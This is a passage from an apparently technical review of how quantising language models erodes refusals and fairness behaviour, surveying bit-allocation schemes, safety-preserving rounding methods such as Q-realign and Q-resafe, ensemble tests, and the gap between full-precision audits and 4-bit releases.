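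The two kinds of bound might protect refusals differently. Suppose one channel in 128 has values of about 100 and the others about 1. If we ignore the rotation, AlignPred with ε = 3% would allow an error of 0.27 in every channel. That is negligible for the large channel but more than a quarter of a typical value in the others. KVComp sets a separate limit for each key channel, so the small channels would keep more detail. KIVI's results with Qwen favour separate limits, since the version with the larger total error kept far more refusals.

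## Choosing precision by a tolerance on safety behaviour

Worst-case error bounds are too loose for language models, but developers could still choose precision as scientists do when compressing data, by first setting a tolerance. Developers would set a limit on how many refusals the model may lose through quantisation, and give more bits to the parts of the model that affect refusals most.

### DeepSZ and additive losses

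*DeepSZ* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2019) uses SZ to shrink image classifiers while keeping the loss of accuracy within a user-set limit. It first deletes most of the weights in the fully connected layers, which hold most of a classifier's parameters. It then compresses one of these layers at a time under several error bounds, leaving the others uncompressed, and measures the accuracy. With three such layers and ten candidate bounds, this takes 30 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,000.

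To choose a combination of error bounds, they assumed that the layers' accuracy losses add up. If compressing one layer lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and compressing another lowers it by 0.2, compressing both should lower it by about 0.3. They then searched for the combination that gives the smallest file while keeping the total predicted loss within the limit. For AlexNet, with a limit of 0.4 points, the search produced error bounds of 0.007, 0.007 and 0.005. Together with the deletions, these bounds made the three layers 45.5 times smaller and lowered accuracy by 0.13 points.

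The assumption comes from treating the errors as small. If we ignore the function between them, two layers multiply their input by W₂W₁. After compression they multiply it by

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁.

Each of the two middle terms depends on only one layer's error. The last term, which the assumption leaves out, depends on both. It is about 0.01% of the result if both errors are 1%, and about 1% if both are 10%, which is typical of 4-bit weights in groups of 32. In tests on AlexNet and VGG-16, Jin and colleagues found that the sum of the layers' separate losses closely matched the total loss as long as the total stayed below about 2 points.

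Language models have many more layers. *SFMP* (2026) counts 224 matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, so choosing between two precisions for each matrix gives 2²²⁴ combinations. Many methods therefore test one layer at a time, as DeepSZ does. *MXSens* (2026), for example, measures the error in the model's final output when only one layer is rounded.

The linearity theorem supports adding up the losses from each layer to predict perplexity. However, *MixQuant* (2026) argues that quantising one layer while keeping the rest at full precision doesn't show how that layer behaves once the layers before it are quantised too. It averages each layer's error over randomly quantised versions of those earlier layers, which gave better bit allocations in three language models.

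### The procedure with refusals

Adding up lost refusals can fail even when the errors add up perfectly, because refusal is a yes-or-no result. Suppose a refusal has a margin of 4, and rounding either of two layers lowers it by 2.5. Each layer on its own leaves the model refusing, so the predicted loss is zero. Rounding both lowers the margin to −1, and the model answers. A developer should therefore add up the changes in each prompt's margin, and only then count flips:

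1. Record the full-precision model's margin on each harmful prompt.
2. Round one layer at a time, at each candidate precision, and record how every margin changes.
3. Set a tolerance, such as a loss of at most 3 refusals in 100.
4. Search for the smallest model whose added changes keep the predicted loss within the tolerance.
5. Quantise the whole model and compare its written answers with the original's.

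The second step takes 89,600 short runs, one for each combination of 224 matrices, two precisions and 200 prompts. The runs can be short if the margin at the first token is informative, but it wasn't for most of Mistral's failures with a 4-bit cache.

Calculus gives an estimate that takes less computation. Standard training software can calculate the slope of a prompt's margin with respect to every weight in the full-precision model. If the slope for one weight is 3 and rounding lowers that weight by 0.034, the margin falls by about 0.10. Multiplying each weight's slope by its rounding error and adding up the results estimates the change in the final margin without running the quantised model. The estimate leaves out the terms that involve several errors at once, which may be large at 4 bits, so it would need testing.

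Developers already use parts of this procedure. *A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization* (2026) speeds up Gemma-3-1B under a limit on lost quality. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues measure safety instead, by rounding one layer at a time and recording the rise in a training loss on safety examples. They use these measurements to choose layers for further training rather than to assign bits. The layers they found sensitive differed from those picked by two scores designed for deciding which weights to delete.

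The tolerance also needs a rule for uncertainty. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) studied stereotypes in the written answers of quantised models. One of his rules fails a version if it endorses stereotypes at least 3 points more often and the 95% interval for the change lies above zero. Kaya calls two versions equivalent only if the 90% interval lies within 5 points of zero. If a small test finds no change on average but its interval runs from −8 to +8, the model passes Ferrara's rule and fails Kaya's. Kaya's rule is safer for a release because a developer can't pass it by testing too few prompts.

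### Putting safety into the rounding

Methods that rotate and rescale a model before rounding usually choose the transformation that gives the smallest output error. Wee and colleagues choose it with a contrastive alignment loss, which compares the quantised model with two full-precision versions, one from before safety training and one from after it:

loss = D(after, quantised) − 0.75 · D(before, quantised).

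D measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probabilities. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two full-precision versions. Minimising the loss moves the quantised model's probabilities towards those of the safety-trained version and away from those of the earlier one.

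The table shows Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights and activations. At full precision, the model had a perplexity of 7.23 and a SafetyBench score of 62.6.

| What the program minimises | Squared output error | Perplexity | SafetyBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared output error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 57.2 |
| Difference in probabilities | 0.449 | 8.28 | 58.0 |
| Contrastive alignment loss | 0.456 | 8.41 | 60.1 |

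The version with the smallest error had the lowest safety score, which is hard to explain with any theory that considers only the size of the error. But the gain is modest. Replacing 0.75 with four other settings gave scores of 58.1 to 59.0, and the advantage over the best competing method was 0.8 points on Llama 2 7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. SafetyBench is also a multiple-choice test, although Wee and colleagues report that their Qwen model resisted AdvBench attacks better too. Their method changes what the program is meant to preserve and uses no error bound.

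*Q-realign*, by Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the idea of a margin. For each layer of a safety-trained model, they find a linear boundary between the internal vectors of harmful and harmless prompts. They then choose the rounding settings so that harmless prompts keep their original vectors and harmful ones move away from the boundary. If m is a harmful prompt's signed distance from the boundary, up to a scale factor, the penalty is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This is 0.69 at m = 0 and 0.05 at m = 3, so harmful prompts with small margins have more influence on the choice of settings.

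Tan and colleagues used this to repair models damaged by fine-tuning rather than by rounding. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful, then quantised it to 8 bits. The repair lowered the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on the new task fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. The method widens margins without estimating how much error they must withstand, and the 8-bit tests don't show whether it would protect a 4-bit model.

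### Protecting the most sensitive weights

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) give each weight a score based on slopes:

score = average (slope of safety loss)² − average (slope of general loss)².

They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The squared slope has a basis in error theory, since it approximates how quickly the loss grows with the square of a weight's error. But the score leaves out the size of that error, so it can be high for a weight that already lies on an allowed value and needs no protection.

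In the main test, 60% of the weights stayed at 16 bits. The average was 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit model uses. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would lower the average to 6.4.

The protected model also didn't preserve the original's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 15.2% of harmful requests in Korean at full precision and 9.6% with ordinary AWQ, but 66.1% with protected weights. In English the figures were 83.3%, 80.6% and 90.3%. The increase is welcome, but error theory doesn't explain why a partly rounded model should be so much safer than the original. A tolerance that limits change in both directions would flag this result for investigation, including a check for refusals of harmless requests.

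### Calibration data and repair by training

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how the examples used during quantisation affect safety. They used three methods that train the model as part of quantisation, and gave each method ten examples of one kind at a time: ordinary conversations, examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged the model to obey any instruction, or harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat then complied with harmful requests. The original model complied 0.3% of the time.

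| Method | Bits | Ordinary examples | Examples of obedience | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 8 | 17.1% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| AQLM | 4 | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 8 | 15.1% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 8 | 41.7% | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

These losses probably come mostly from the training. With plain rounding, the 8-bit step is 18 times smaller than the 4-bit one, so losses caused by rounding error should nearly vanish at 8 bits, but the losses here barely fell. Fine-tuning the full-precision model on the same ten examples would show how much damage the training does on its own. The experiment is also weak evidence about GPTQ, which doesn't train the model to imitate the answers in its sample text.

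Q-resafe, the repair Chen and colleagues propose, has the original and quantised models answer the same prompts, then trains the quantised model to prefer the original's answers. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety. It identifies them by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates the effect of deleting the weight rather than rounding it.

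On the 4-bit QLoRA model, Q-resafe cut compliance from 42.3% to 2.4% in 1.2 hours of GPU time. Ordinary preference training also reached 2.4%, but took 3.8 hours, so selecting weights mainly saves time. A developer can use Q-resafe to measure and correct behaviour without a theory of how the errors arose.

Liu and colleagues instead train the model to withstand errors before quantisation. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they add a few further steps. In each, they test a small random change to the weights and its exact opposite, compare the safety loss at the two points, and move the weights towards the one with the lower loss. This in effect lowers the average loss over a neighbourhood of the weights. They prove that one small enough step makes the loss less sensitive to random weight noise, provided that the loss is smooth and ordinary training has converged.

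This method uses error theory more directly than the others, but its proof covers random noise, not rounding. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered.

| Training | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| With further safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| With noise steps as well | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

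Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. The noise steps in this table changed only the layers the earlier tests had identified as sensitive. When Liu and colleagues applied the noise steps to all layers, the model with only its weights in 4-bit did better (6.7%), but the model with 4-bit weights and activations did worse (14.0%).

### An ensemble test for quantised models

Climate scientists check whether a compressed simulation could be mistaken for another run of the original climate model. A language model developer could likewise run the full-precision model many times with different random seeds and check whether the quantised model's output could be mistaken for another of those runs.

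If the full-precision model refuses a prompt with probability p, two of its runs disagree on that prompt with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose a list has 80 prompts that the model always refuses and 20 that it refuses 80% of the time. Two full-precision runs will disagree on about 6 of these prompts, typically give or take 2. If the quantised model disagrees with a full-precision run on 16 prompts, rounding has probably changed the model's behaviour.

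The direction of the flips matters too, since chance should produce about as many in each direction. When Kaya gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit version, 54 responses changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way. If each of the 67 flips were equally likely to go either way, more than 42 would rarely go in the same direction.

Ferrara ran a similar test, sampling five answers to each prompt and checking whether any endorsed a stereotype. Quantising Qwen3.6-27B to between 4 and 8 bits changed the result on 9–13% of prompts, no more than random sampling would. With Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen3.6-27B, the result changed on 22.2% of prompts, compared with 16.6% expected from sampling.

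The strictness of the test depends on what makes the full-precision model's answers vary between runs. Kaya's full-precision models gave identical answers when rerun without random sampling, so every changed answer would count against the quantised model. Changes of hardware or software usually add little variation, but a high sampling temperature adds a lot. The developer should test with the settings that users will have, because raising the temperature would otherwise make the test easier to pass.

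In a climate study, a compression error smaller than the weather's natural variation does little harm. But a language model that answers a harmful request on one run in five already has a safety problem before quantisation, and that variation makes the ensemble test easier for the quantised version to pass. The test should therefore be combined with an absolute limit on harmful answers.

Within those limits, this method would catch a systematic shift, or extra instability, in any behaviour the developer scores, but it would easily miss rare failures. If a quantised model refuses all 500 prompts on a list, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 0.6%, or 6,000 answers per million harmful requests. A total across prompts can also miss a single prompt that changes from always refused to always answered, because one extra flip is well within normal variation. Repeating each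 prompt on both models would reveal that change, but only for prompts on the list.

### Audits at full precision, releases at four bits

All of these checks require someone to test the quantised model. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that this rarely happens. Developers evaluate the full-precision model, and the result is assumed to hold for the compressed version. Kaya notes that the person who makes a 4-bit copy is often a third party running a single command.

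In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype and counted how often they challenged it, corrected it or declined. The share of such responses stayed within 5 points of full precision down to 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Bonsai-27B still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests, so an audit that tested only refusals would have missed that it endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its articles, compared with 7.7% for the full-precision Qwen.

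Broken output can also mislead an audit. At 2.79 bits, Qwen challenged stereotypes 24.8 points less often, but 26% of its answers just repeated the article's opening. Among the answers that continued the article, the drop was only 3.0 points. One of the two judge models initially labelled many of the repetitions as endorsements.

Ferrara recommends that evaluations state the precision and configuration tested and include long written answers in several languages. A format's name isn't enough to identify the precision, since the "3-bit" files in his study store 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight. The file doesn't determine the precision of the arithmetic either, because different software may multiply the same weights in 16 or 4 bits.

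Ferrara cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples of rules that increasingly rely on model evaluations. He quotes no provision on quantised releases from either, so his article doesn't establish whether they already require a separate test for those releases. Any such requirement would also have to specify who must test a quantised copy made by someone other than the original developer.
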